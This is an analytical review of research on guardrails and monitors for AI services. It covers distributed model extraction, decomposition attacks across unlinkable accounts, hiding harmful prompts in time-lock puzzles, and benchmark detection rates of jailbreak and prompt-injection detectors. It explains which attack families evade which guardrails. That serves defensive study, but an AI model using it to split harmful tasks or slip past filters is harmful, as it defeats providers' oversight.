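An attacker can spread queries over many accounts so that no single account sends enough to stand out. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, considers a provider that has failed to link such accounts through payment, network or device data. The provider can still look each week for groups of accounts whose queries are unusually similar.

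Genuine users form such groups too. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework, and a company's software may send the same template from several accounts. A monitor can detect a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive benign group that week. Khilar calls this the benign-coordination barrier and describes it with four propositions, all standard arguments applied to this problem. In the formulas, α is the false-alarm rate that the provider accepts, such as 1%.

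**Benign groups that behave like the campaign.** Suppose that each week, with probability π, a benign group appears whose queries have exactly the same distribution as the campaign's. The monitor is then equally likely to raise an alarm in a week with this group as in a week with the campaign. If that probability were above α/π, the benign group alone would push the false-alarm rate above π × α/π = α, the maximum allowed. The detection rate is therefore at most α/π.

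If α is 1% and a matching class of students appears one week in five, the detection rate can be at most 5%. If the class appears every week, the limit falls to 1%, which is no better than chance. If it appears in fewer than 1% of weeks, the formula sets no limit.

The match with natural traffic has to be exact, including how the accounts' queries relate to one another. Relays may come closest because they forward requests from real customers. But a relay might mix several customers' conversations in one account or forward only valuable requests, and either could make its traffic look different from that of genuine users. Khilar did not simulate relays, so how well they match is still unknown.

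**The threshold rises with the number of benign groups.** If an average week has ν benign groups and their scores are independent, the monitor has to set its threshold so that only about α/ν of them exceed it. With α at 1%, a campaign has to score higher than 99% of benign groups to be flagged when there is one group a week, and higher than 99.98% when there are 50.

This is the weakest of the four results in practice. In Khilar's data, the threshold for one of the main detectors stayed flat as the number of accounts grew, which contradicts the assumption of independent groups. Khilar uses the proposition only as a qualitative guide.

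**A small difference buys time.** Even if weekly scores with and without a campaign differ only slightly, evidence accumulates from week to week. The best possible test needs an average of about

ln(1/α) / D weeks.

In this formula, D is the relative entropy, not the detection rate, and α is the chance that the test ever raises a false alarm. The relative entropy measures how much evidence an average week of the campaign provides. It is the logarithm of how many times likelier a week's score is with the campaign than without it, averaged over weeks with the campaign.

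With α at 1%, ln(1/α) is about 4.6, so detection takes about nine weeks if D is 0.5 and 92 weeks if D is 0.05. A campaign that more closely resembles natural traffic takes longer to detect, but it is undetectable only if D is zero. The formula assumes that weeks are independent, that the campaign continues unchanged, and that the provider knows both distributions. A real provider has to estimate natural traffic from past weeks, which limits how much evidence one week can contribute. Khilar calculates that with 320 past windows for comparison, even an obvious campaign takes about three weeks to flag at α = 1%.

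**The number of extra useful queries an attacker can send without detection grows with the square root of traffic.** Suppose a share p of genuine queries would be useful to the attacker. A campaign that sends the same share of useful queries, and otherwise copies natural traffic, provides no evidence of an attack. Useful queries beyond that share are the extra ones, and they can expose the campaign.

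For a slightly higher share c, each query provides evidence of about (c − p)² / (2p(1 − p)). If the attacker sends n queries, of which m are useful beyond the expected pn, then c − p = m/n, and the total evidence is m² / (2p(1 − p)n). Keeping this below ln(1/α) gives

m ≤ √(2p(1 − p) × n × ln(1/α)).

Khilar works this out for a campaign of 1,640 queries a week over twelve weeks, or 19,680 in total. In the recorded chats used for the study, p was 1.48%. With α at 1%, the calculation is

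√(2 × 0.0148 × 0.9852 × 19,680 × 4.605) ≈ 51.

At the natural rate of 1.48%, the attacker would get about 291 useful queries, and 51 more would raise the share to about 1.74%. Sending four times as many queries would only double the extra useful queries, to about 103, because they grow with the square root of traffic. But the useful queries at the natural rate grow in proportion to traffic, so an attacker whose task is already common among genuine users is much less constrained.

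The figure of 51 also assumes an ideal monitor that already knows which accounts to watch. Khilar also considers a monitor that knows what type of user each account resembles but not which accounts are working together. If 0.25% of 100,000 accounts genuinely work on the attacker's task, about 14 attacker accounts could pose as these users for twelve weeks before the evidence passed the same level. This number grows with the square root of the service's total number of accounts. Real providers have less information than either monitor. Khilar's tests on recorded traffic, described later, show how much worse practical detectors do.

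### Identical traffic with different consequences

Khilar's propositions measure how much the attacker's queries differ from genuine ones. In a decomposition attack, every request may be one that a genuine user would send, and the harm comes from what someone does with the answers. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that a service can't always tell from its own records whether such an attack has happened.

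They give the defender every advantage except one. It has the full history of requests, knows exactly which accounts the service can link, has unlimited computing power, and can even be told which part of a harmful task each answer provides. It doesn't know who combines the answers outside the service. The proof compares two situations:

1. A harmful task needs three answers, A, B and C. Three accounts with no visible connection each ask for one of them.
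2. In the first situation, one attacker controls all three accounts. In the second, the accounts belong to three strangers who each want one answer for their own work.
3. The text, timing, order and account details are the same in both situations.
4. The guardrail has the same information when the first request arrives, so it makes the same decision. The history is then still the same when the second request arrives, and so on. If the guardrail makes random choices, the proof gives it the same random numbers in both situations.
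5. If the guardrail releases all three answers, the attacker completes the task in the first situation, but nobody does in the second.

The visible traffic is identical in both situations, so the total variation distance between them is zero. Better analysis of that traffic doesn't help, because the embeddings, classifier scores, draft answers and the model's internal activations are also the same.

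This proof shows that three strangers could have produced the traffic, but not that this is likely. If strangers almost never made these three requests close together, a guardrail could reasonably treat the combination as suspicious. A second theorem therefore makes the stronger assumption that there are genuine requests for each part of the task, and that nothing visible makes any one request for a part more likely than the others to be the attacker's.

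Under this assumption, a guardrail can stop attacks only by blocking genuine users at the same rate. Suppose a task has three parts, and for each attack request there are 10 genuine requests for the first part, 20 for the second and 50 for the third. The cheapest defense is to block the first part, since the attacker needs all three. To stop the attack half the time, the guardrail has to block an average of five genuine requests, and to stop it every time it has to block all ten. In general, the lowest possible attack success rate is

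1 − B/N,

where B is the average number of genuine requests blocked, and N is the number of genuine requests for the least requested part, added up over all the tasks the service wants to protect. N is 10 in the example. If the service is willing to block only 1% of the 80 genuine requests, B is 0.8 and the attack still succeeds 92% of the time.

The result changes if account information helps distinguish attackers from genuine users. If genuine requests come from established accounts and attack requests from new ones, blocking new accounts can stop attacks while affecting few genuine users. This works only until the attacker tries again, because each block stops only one attempt. With the same 1% budget and five attempts per part, the minimum success rate in the example rises from 92% to about 98%.

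However, this increase depends on how the service counts harm to genuine users, who also retry after a block. If its budget for wrongful blocks is counted in requests, blocking one user five times uses five times as much of it. If the service instead counts each genuine user once, and only when all their attempts fail, the theoretical limit doesn't depend on the number of attempts.

A more serious problem with retries is that the attacker learns which requests pass, while the service doesn't learn whether its blocks were correct. If each part the attacker needs has a fixed, nonzero chance of passing on every attempt, an attacker with unlimited independent attempts will eventually get them all. A service can prevent this by making attempts difficult or expensive, or by always blocking one necessary part, but always blocking a part also denies it to genuine users who need it.

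The theorems apply most directly to services where anyone can open new accounts and many genuine users ask for the same things as the attacker. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from public data how often people combine answers outside a service. They therefore ran their experiments, covered later, on constructed traffic, so the results don't measure how common such attacks are.

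### Limiting what the answers reveal

A provider that can't tell who is combining its answers could try to limit what anyone learns from them. *LLM Censorship* (2023) pointed out that permissible outputs can be combined into a forbidden one, and *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) developed a way to measure the problem.

They distinguish two kinds of attacker. A security adversary wants the model to produce a particular forbidden output, and either gets it or doesn't. An inferential adversary wants to know something, and can become gradually more confident of a forbidden answer without ever receiving it in full. Glukhov and colleagues measure this gain as

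leakage = p₁ × ln(p₁ / p₀),

where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities that the attacker gives to the correct answer before and after questioning the model. Going from 10% to 90% is a leakage of 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. Going from 0.1% to 0.9% is also a ninefold increase, but the leakage is only about 0.02, because the attacker still has little confidence in the answer.

To be safe in this sense, a provider has to keep the expected leakage from k answers below a limit, whichever k questions the attacker chooses. If each answer leaks at most ε, k answers leak at most k × ε plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. This term is zero under certain conditions, for example if the answers are independent given what the attacker already believes.

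Suppose a provider accepts a total leakage of 0.5 over 50 questions, or 0.01 per question. Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple mechanism that randomly returns either the model's answer or a blank one. If the most revealing answer would leak 0.5, the provider can return only 0.01/0.5, or 2%, of the answers. Genuine users lose 98% of the model's usefulness on every question where the provider uses the mechanism.

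A more sophisticated mechanism might work better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that any mechanism of this kind also limits what genuine users can learn. They can learn a lot only if their subject has little to do with the forbidden one, or if the answers make attackers more confident of something permissible. A biologist whose work overlaps with weapons research would be limited the most.

No current service could apply this theory directly. The provider would need a list of forbidden questions and answers, an estimate of what attackers already know, and a measure of how much the most revealing possible query would leak. It would also need k, the number of questions each attacker can ask. An attacker who opens a second account that the provider can't link to the first gets another k questions, so the guarantee fails in the situation that Sun and colleagues study.

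### Filters with less computing power than the model

The limits described so far apply even to guardrails with unlimited computing power. Real guardrails usually have much less computing power than the models they protect, since a filter as large as the model would be slow and expensive. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference can make malicious prompts computationally undetectable.

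The main proof uses time-lock puzzles, which anyone can solve, but only after a known amount of computation. In the best-known design, the solver squares a number a set number of times, at each step keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two primes. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so adding more computers doesn't help. The puzzle's creator knows the two primes and can use them to take a shortcut.

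For example, suppose n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. The slow way takes ten squarings and gives 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can instead divide 2¹⁰, or 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keep the remainder of 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. Anyone can factor 77, but cryptographers believe that factoring n is infeasible if n is large enough.

In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle whose digits look random, then uses those digits to choose which ordinary-looking prompt to send. The model has enough computing time to recover and solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. A test with the same computing time as the model could distinguish these prompts from genuine ones, so they are not statistically indistinguishable.

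The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. This is a standard assumption in cryptography, though not a proven fact.
- Genuine prompts are varied enough to hide the puzzle in.
- The filter is much faster than the model and has no access to its internal workings.
- The model behaves in the required way. Ball and colleagues construct such a model for the proof, and acknowledge that its behavior may be contrived.

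The last assumption matters most for interpreting the result. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that the result should hold for any filter-based system. The theorem proves that there are models that no such filter can protect, so nobody can guarantee that an external filter will protect a model they know nothing about. It doesn't prove that every existing model has this weakness.

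*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), a later version by the same researchers, argues that real guardrails fit the assumption about computing power, citing Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models. But some services don't meet the assumption about access. OpenAI's activation classifiers read the model's internal computations while it writes, by which point the model would already have solved any puzzle. The theorem about prompt filters doesn't cover such a monitor, but the monitor might still miss the attack.

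The 2025 version also has theorems for more powerful filters, which can run for any polynomial time (roughly, any feasible amount). These theorems assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, either through a shared secret key or through a public key whose matching secret key only the model has. That assumption could hold for a model that someone has deliberately sabotaged, but not for one whose developer controls its training and doesn't want to help attackers.

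Another theorem shows that for any model, one can define a second model and a measure of harm such that no efficient response filter can tell harmful outputs from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But the harm in this theorem is hidden in the text, and revealing it may take far more computation than the filter has. Ball and colleagues point out that if harm is easy to recognize in an answer, an output filter is easy to build. The theorem is therefore more relevant to something like a complicated business plan with harmful long-term effects than to a recipe for a bomb.

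*LLM Censorship* argues that judging an output by its meaning can be undecidable, meaning no algorithm can get every case right. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives another impossibility result, for defenses that change prompts in a continuous way while preserving their usefulness. It doesn't cover discontinuous filters, combinations of defenses or human review, so it has little bearing on a guardrail that blocks prompts that score above a threshold. None of these results rules out a guardrail that catches most attacks.

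They also have little to do with benign-looking queries such as membership-inference questions, which contain no hidden instruction for a larger filter to uncover.

### Evidence from outside the query text

Adding another kind of evidence can increase the total variation distance but never reduce it, because a detector can ignore the extra evidence. Suppose attackers and doctors send a clinic's chatbot identical questions, but 30% of the attackers' questions come from accounts less than a day old, compared with 1% of the doctors'. Flagging questions from new accounts then catches 30% of the attackers' questions and wrongly flags 1% of the doctors', even though the text alone can't distinguish the two groups.

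Sun and colleagues list evidence that their proof doesn't cover, including reliable identity checks, payment records, reputation, and trustworthy information about what users did with the answers. Links between accounts are especially useful against decomposition because they help a monitor reassemble the pieces of a task. Khilar likewise recommends combining query monitoring with such links.

A provider can also create new evidence. Khilar suggests slowing down a suspicious group of accounts at random times, which an attacker can't predict, and checking whether the group's work moves to other accounts. But a legitimate company with backup accounts might also move its work, and the test slows down genuine users if the suspicion is wrong.

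Authorization, which controls what each user may access, can make detection unnecessary. If the clinic's chatbot searches only the records that the logged-in user is allowed to open, an outsider's questions reveal nothing about other patients, however ordinary they look. This doesn't stop a doctor from misusing legitimate access, and it is hard to apply to a public chatbot whose knowledge is meant to be available to everyone. Stricter identity checks also reduce privacy and exclude genuine users who can't or don't want to prove who they are.

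## Benchmark tests: how detection rates differ between attack types

Researchers test existing guardrails on benchmarks, which are collections of prompts labeled harmful or benign. They send the same prompts to several guardrails and count how many each one flags. A guardrail may catch nearly every example of one attack and almost none of another. Guardrails also tend to do worse on newly written prompts than on published ones, for reasons that are only partly clear.

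### Ten guardrails on published and new prompts

Young's November 2025 study tested ten publicly downloadable guardrails on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Nine of the guardrails come from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and Allen AI, and the tenth is a community version of Llama Guard. Young took 800 harmful prompts from three published collections and created 145 new ones, 135 of them harmful. Most of the benign prompts came from OpenAssistant, a collection of ordinary conversations. Each guardrail classified each prompt once.

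Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best, classifying 85.3% of all prompts correctly. It caught 82.0% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 8.8% of the benign ones. The community version of Llama Guard did worst, with an accuracy of 38.0%.

The 95% confidence intervals for these accuracies are 83.4% to 87.1% and 35.5% to 40.5%. To calculate each interval, Young 10,000 times drew 1,445 results at random from the guardrail's actual results, allowing repeats. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting accuracies. It indicates how much the accuracy might change with another sample of similar prompts, but not how accurate the guardrail would be on a different kind of prompt.

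Young reports detection rates of 54% to 91% for the published categories of prompts, but only 3% to 50% for the new ones. The guardrails did worst on "business attacks", with an error rate of 96.8%. The best guardrail in this category, Meta's LlamaGuard-3-1B, caught only 7 of the 28 prompts. Error rates were 89% for "boundary cases", 84% for both "complex adversarial" and "subtle adversarial" prompts, and 77% for "advanced attacks", compared with 9% to 28% for the published JailbreakBench categories.

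NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B sometimes answered prompts instead of classifying them. This happened in 13.6% of Nemotron's responses and 11.1% of Granite's. A few of these answers contained the material that the guardrail was supposed to block. Such answers would harm users only if an application displayed the guardrail's output, but a guardrail that returns no classification also can't be relied on to stop an attack.

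### How large the drop is

Young compared accuracy on published and new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on published prompts to 33.8% on new ones.

However, the published group contains about 500 benign prompts, and the new group contains only ten. A guardrail that rarely flags anything gets most of the benign prompts right, so its accuracy will fall on the new group even if it catches the same share of attacks in both. Detection rates give a fairer comparison, and one can estimate them from Young's other figures:

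1. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or about 767.
2. It classified 33.8% of the 145 new prompts correctly, or 49.
3. If it passed the ten new benign prompts at its usual rate, about nine of those 49 were benign. It therefore caught about 40 of the 135 new harmful prompts, or 30%.
4. The remaining 727 were among the 800 published harmful prompts, which gives a detection rate of 91%.

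The same calculation works for the nine guardrails in Young's comparison, which leaves out the community version of Llama Guard:

| Guardrail | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Estimated detection, published | Estimated detection, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
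| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 49% | 23% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 49% | 19% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 25% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

The three strongest guardrails still lose between 39 and 61 points, far more than chance could explain, since Young puts the margin of error for the new prompts at about 8 points. But LlamaGuard-3-8B's reported drop of 26 points almost disappears, because the model missed most attacks in both groups.

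Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B may be better choices where new attacks are likely, since their accuracy fell the least. This is doubtful, because both wrongly flagged more than a third of benign prompts, and a small drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a guardrail works well. For example, a guardrail that flagged half of all prompts at random would show no drop.

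### Smaller and larger guardrails

Young also found that smaller guardrails were more accurate than larger ones from the same family. ShieldGemma-2B had an accuracy of 62.4%, compared with 54.7% for ShieldGemma-9B, and LlamaGuard-3-1B had 59.9%, compared with 48.4% for LlamaGuard-3-8B. (The numbers in the names are billions of parameters.)

The Llama Guard result may only reflect how readily each model flags prompts. The smaller model flagged 36% of benign prompts and the larger one 3%, and flagging more prompts raises accuracy on a test where 65% of prompts are harmful. For ShieldGemma-2B, the wording of its instructions mattered more than its size. Its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven instruction templates.

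*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) compared two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with thresholds set so that each flagged 1% of benign prompts. The version with 86 million parameters caught 47% of direct prompt injections, and the one with 22 million caught 16%. These results don't support choosing a smaller guardrail for better detection, although it may be cheaper to run.

### Llama Guard, JBShield and GradSafe

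In September 2026, Min and colleagues compared Llama Guard 3, which classifies a prompt by its text alone, with JBShield and GradSafe, which use the model's internal signals. They ran all three on encrypted prompts, and the decisions matched those on ordinary text in 99.7% of cases.

They tested six families of attack and reported the share that each guardrail let through. Subtracting those figures from 100% gives the detection rates:

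| Attack family | Items | Llama Guard 3 | JBShield | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJP (human-written jailbreaks) | 1,000 | 66.4% | 4.6% | 40.1% |
| GCG (optimized) | 100 | 97.0% | 28.0% | 23.0% |
| AutoDAN (optimized) | 100 | 79.0% | 54.0% | 96.0% |
| DrAttack (implicit) | 100 | 61.0% | 48.0% | 58.0% |
| MultiJail (multilingual) | 315 | 62.9% | 2.9% | 8.9% |
| ActorAttack (several turns) | 600 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

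Llama Guard caught the most attacks in five of the six families, but GradSafe did better on AutoDAN. All three guardrails missed nearly every ActorAttack session, in which the attacker works toward the harmful goal over several messages.

Llama Guard also raised the most false alarms. It flagged 11 of 805 everyday instructions from AlpacaEval (1.4%) and 22 of 1,000 borderline prompts from OR-Bench (2.2%). Across both sets, GradSafe flagged three prompts and JBShield flagged one. In practice, GradSafe and JBShield therefore had much higher thresholds for flagging a prompt, and they might have caught more attacks if Min and colleagues had allowed them as many false alarms as Llama Guard.

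Catching an attack doesn't always prevent harm. JBShield flagged 54 of the 100 AutoDAN prompts, but the attack success rate was 2%, the same as with no guardrail. JBShield didn't lower the success rate for any of the six attack families, so the attacks it caught would have failed anyway. This fits Karne's finding that guardrails more often flag requests that the model would refuse. Llama Guard did reduce the success rate for GCG, from 13% to 2%.

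*GuardrailAgent* reports better results for its own system, which checks both prompts and responses. On one open model, the system caught 93.9% of jailbreaks, compared with 72.0% for the strongest alternative. The prompt check alone caught 93.1%, so checking responses added less than one percentage point. The attacks it caught every time include AutoDAN and GPTFuzz, both published methods that a developer can prepare for.

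### Detection at equal false-alarm rates

Setting every guardrail to the same false-alarm rate makes the comparison fairer. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, did this with GradSafe and three other detectors that use a model's internal signals, including a linear probe and MTK, which compares a prompt's hidden states with those of 1,600 stored examples. They set the thresholds using prompts from real users and tested the detectors on four open models with twelve families of published attacks.

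With a target of 1% false alarms, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across the twelve families. With a 5% target, MTK on Llama-3 had the highest average, 74.2%. Its average AUC was 0.962, but it caught only 17.4% of attacks with the 1% target.

Detection rates differ even more between attack families than the averages show, and the same attack can be easy or hard to detect depending on which model the detector monitors. At the 5% target, MTK on Llama-3 caught 95.6% of AutoDAN prompts but only 0.2% of SAA prompts, which carry an optimized string of characters. On Mistral, another open model, it caught every SAA prompt but only 10.8% of AutoDAN prompts.

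A simple perplexity filter caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, even at the 1% target, because the string that SAA adds is so improbable. But across all twelve attack families, the filter's average detection rate was between 8.5% and 17.1%. An attack with an obvious feature is therefore easy to detect only if the guardrail measures that feature.

Small changes in the threshold can also change detection rates sharply. For MTK on Llama-2, lowering the threshold raised the measured false-alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6% and detection of SAA prompts from 11.4% to 100%, because nearly all of these prompts had scores just below the first threshold. A table that listed only one of these results would suggest that the detector misses most SAA prompts or that it catches all of them.

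### What 60 examples can support

Ahmed and colleagues' tests of Reflex-Guard showed a similar jump. At the normal threshold, it caught all 60 GCG prompts but none of the 60 DrAttack prompts. At a threshold of 0.03, it reportedly caught all 60 DrAttack prompts with no false alarms on 2,000 benign prompts. DrAttack detection fell to 75% at 0.04, 58% at 0.05 and zero at 0.07.

Sixty examples are enough to show a large difference between attack families. A guardrail with a true detection rate of 95% would catch 60 independent prompts in a row only about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). Catching all 60 therefore suggests a true rate of at least 95%, and catching none suggests a rate of at most 5%. Similarly, no false alarms in 2,000 benign prompts suggests a false-alarm rate below about 0.15%, which would still allow up to 1,500 false alarms a day on a million benign queries.

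These calculations assume that the prompts are independent examples of what the guardrail will encounter later. The DrAttack prompts may not be, because their scores were tightly clustered, as they would be if the prompts were variations on a few templates. Sixty near-copies provide much less evidence than 60 different attacks. Ahmed and colleagues also recommended the threshold of 0.03 from results for the same 60 prompts, so they would need new DrAttack prompts to test it properly.

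The source of the benign prompts is also unclear. Ahmed and colleagues report sampling 15,000 prompts from AlpacaEval, using most for training and 2,000 for testing, but AlpacaEval contained only 805 prompts when Min and colleagues used it. The 15,000 may have come from a different collection, or they may include repeats that appear in both training and testing. Since the paper's precision figures already conflict with its report of no false alarms, an operator shouldn't rely on that result.

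### Missing surface marks

Strong guardrails do much worse on new prompts. Young's explanation is that published prompts usually state a harmful aim openly, while the new ones place it in a plausible professional context. A guardrail that relies on explicit wording would then have fewer cues to detect.

Guardrails differ in which attack types they catch. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested several guardrails on about 105,000 prompts. Fomin works at Zenity, a security company, but the two guardrails described here come from Meta. Prompt Guard 2, which looks for attack wording, caught 100% of attempts to extract a secret password but only 36.7% of openly harmful requests. Llama Guard, which looks for harmful topics, caught 97.4% of the harmful requests but only 15.2% of the extraction attempts. Their false-alarm rates were 0.4% and 3.0%, respectively. Neither caught more than 38% of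 indirect injections.

Biswas looked more closely at indirect injection, using the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 and a detector from ProtectAI. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the benign prompts in a collection of direct injections, then kept it fixed. The three detectors caught between 86% and 99% of jailbreaks. But when a document contained an instruction that changed the model's task without asking for anything harmful, ProtectAI's detector and the larger Prompt Guard each caught 31% (95% confidence interval about 23% to 38%), and the smaller Prompt Guard caught 3%.

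However, the false-alarm rates rose above 1%. The larger Prompt Guard flagged 16.6% of the benign prompts in the jailbreak test, which makes its 99% detection rate less impressive. ProtectAI's detector did worse than guessing at finding hidden instructions in documents, flagging 30.7% of the documents that contained one and 39.7% of the harmless ones.

Biswas then varied the wording and location of instructions independently, testing harmful and harmless wording both alone and inside a document. A detector designed for indirect injection should give a higher score when an instruction appears inside a document, where it doesn't belong, but none of the three did so consistently. For harmless wording, the average score from ProtectAI's detector fell from 0.52 to 0.07 when the instruction was inside a document. The larger Prompt Guard scored harmlessly worded instructions at 0.005 or less in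 both locations.

This is good evidence that the detectors don't recognize an injection by its structure. It is weaker evidence that they rely on harmful wording, because the average scores for harmful instructions were also low, at 0.23 or less. ProtectAI's detector even scored harmful instructions lower than harmless ones when the instructions appeared alone.

An attack with more telltale signs is not always easier to detect. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK on 850 harmful requests in the SAA format, with and without the string of characters. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.7% of the prompts with the string and 96.9% of those without it. A perplexity filter can easily detect the string, but adding it made the prompts less like what MTK recognized as an attack.

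### Familiar training data

Another explanation is that guardrails do well on published prompts because their developers trained them on those prompts or very similar ones. Young considers this possible but could not prove it, because the drop could also come from differences in style or difficulty.

Fomin tested the effect of familiarity by training new detectors, so that the training data was known. The detectors were linear probes on hidden states, trained on prompts from 18 collections. In the usual test, part of each collection is used for training and the rest for testing. Fomin compared this with training the probe on all but one collection and testing it on the one left out.

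For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 when the collection was new to the probe. Across four models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4% on a collection of password-extraction attempts, but by only 1.2 points on another collection. Fomin found no malicious prompts in more than one collection. A detector can therefore benefit from learning a collection's style without having seen the exact test prompts.

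What the probes learned about each collection is less clear. A separate classifier identified a prompt's collection with 89% accuracy, so the information was available. But when Fomin removed 14 features that seemed specific to particular collections, the AUC barely changed. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that those features caused the drop.

Tehabsim and colleagues provide more direct evidence by changing a detector's stored examples. They replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious examples with prompts in the SAA format, none of which appeared in the test, and then reset the threshold to 5% false alarms. On Llama-3, detection of SAA prompts rose from 0.2% to 100%. When they replaced the same 200 examples with ordinary harmful prompts, detection of SAA prompts stayed at 0.2%.

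But after the examples were added, average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7% on Llama-3 and from 47.2% to 9.5% on Mistral. Detection of SAA prompts also fell on Mistral. Developers can't assume that adding examples of every new attack will steadily improve a guardrail, at least with this kind of detector.

*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) reports that a detector called FrameShield did nearly as well, in most cases, on jailbreaks whose harmful goals were absent from its calibration data as on those whose goals were included. Detectors may handle a new goal more easily than a new form of attack.

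Prompts in the same attack category can also differ in how familiar they are to a detector. When Fomin left out one collection at a time, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of prompts from AdvBench but only 42.8% of those from HarmBench, although both collections contain harmful requests. For indirect injection, it caught 98.9% of one collection but had 63.1% accuracy on another that was 95% malicious. A single detection rate for "harmful requests" or "indirect injection" depends heavily on which collection the researchers chose.

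### Ambiguous intent

Some of the new prompts may also be hard to classify because they are not clearly malicious. One of Young's sample boundary cases is a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. Someone could misuse the answer, but most people who ask this probably want to avoid an accident. The guardrails passed 88% of boundary cases, and Young counted these as misses.

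The people who labeled Young's new prompts agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). This shows that they applied the labels consistently, but it can't show whether most people who send such prompts have bad intentions.

Automatic labels can also overstate how harmful responses are. Tehabsim and colleagues examined 40 responses that a judge based on HarmBench had classified as harmful, and found that only three contained harmful information someone could act on. Min and colleagues also used a HarmBench judge, so their attack success rates may overstate the real harm.

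Young's study can't show how much each explanation contributes, because the new prompts differ from the published ones in wording, source and clarity of intent at once. A better test would pair each new harmful prompt with real questions from people who work in the same field. Young's new set has only ten benign prompts, too few to measure how often a guardrail would flag such questions. Qwen3Guard-8B detected 30% of the new attacks, but if it also flagged 30% of these questions, it would be no better than chance at telling the two apart.

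## Why reported detection rates are hard to compare

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) reports detection rates of 73%, 2% and 95% for the same guardrail, PIGuard. The first two come from the same malicious texts with different thresholds. The third comes from another benchmark, whose training examples PIGuard's developers had used. All three are correct, but any one alone would mislead a reader about how well PIGuard works.

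### Two guardrails that swap places

Liu tested guardrails that check the output of an AI agent's tools, such as emails or calendar entries, for instructions planted by an attacker. Two of the guardrails are general-purpose language models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Liu gave each model the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output tries to make the assistant do something the user didn't request. The score is the probability the model gives to "Yes" rather than "No".

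The test used 432 outputs with planted instructions and 585 benign ones from AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks. The counts below follow from Liu's percentages:

| | Llama judge | Qwen judge |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious outputs flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | 376 (87.0%) | 335 (77.5%) |
| Benign outputs flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | 69 (11.8%) | 39 (6.7%) |
| Malicious outputs flagged at a 1% false-alarm rate | 239 (55.3%) | 248 (57.4%) |

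At the default threshold, the Llama judge catches 41 more attacks than the Qwen judge but also wrongly flags 30 more benign outputs. If each judge is limited to about six of these false alarms, the Qwen judge catches slightly more attacks.

The 95% confidence interval is 52.5% to 62.7% for the Qwen judge and 26.6% to 75.2% for the Llama judge, so either could be ahead on a new sample, and the result doesn't establish that the Qwen judge is better. But the comparison shows that the Llama judge's lead at the default threshold isn't evidence that it separates attacks from benign text more effectively.

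Which detector performs better can also depend on the false-alarm rate used for the comparison. In the tests on Llama-3 by Tehabsim and colleagues, MTK had a higher detection rate than the linear probe at the 5% target (74.2% against 68.3%) but a much lower one at 1% (17.4% against 41.6%). An operator who can tolerate only a 1% false-alarm rate would choose the wrong detector from the 5% results.

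Using the same numerical threshold for every guardrail doesn't make their detection rates comparable. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained one detector five times, changing only the random seed, and each time picked the threshold that gave the best F1 score. The five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. They ran other developers' detectors at the default threshold of 0.5, so they avoid comparing detection rates between those detectors and their own.

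Even when a paper states its threshold, the error rate it reports may be wrong. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) rechecked published results for 21 classifiers based on text similarity. The original software had estimated error rates by interpolating between points on the ROC curve instead of counting errors at the threshold. One classifier's reported false-alarm rate was 50%, but a direct count found 23 false alarms out of 1,500, or 1.5%.

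### The choice of benign prompts

A threshold that flags 5% of benign prompts in one dataset can flag a much higher share in another. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On real users' prompts from ToxicChat, the same threshold flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Other detectors had the same problem. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, thresholds set on Dolly produced false-alarm rates above the 5% target in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

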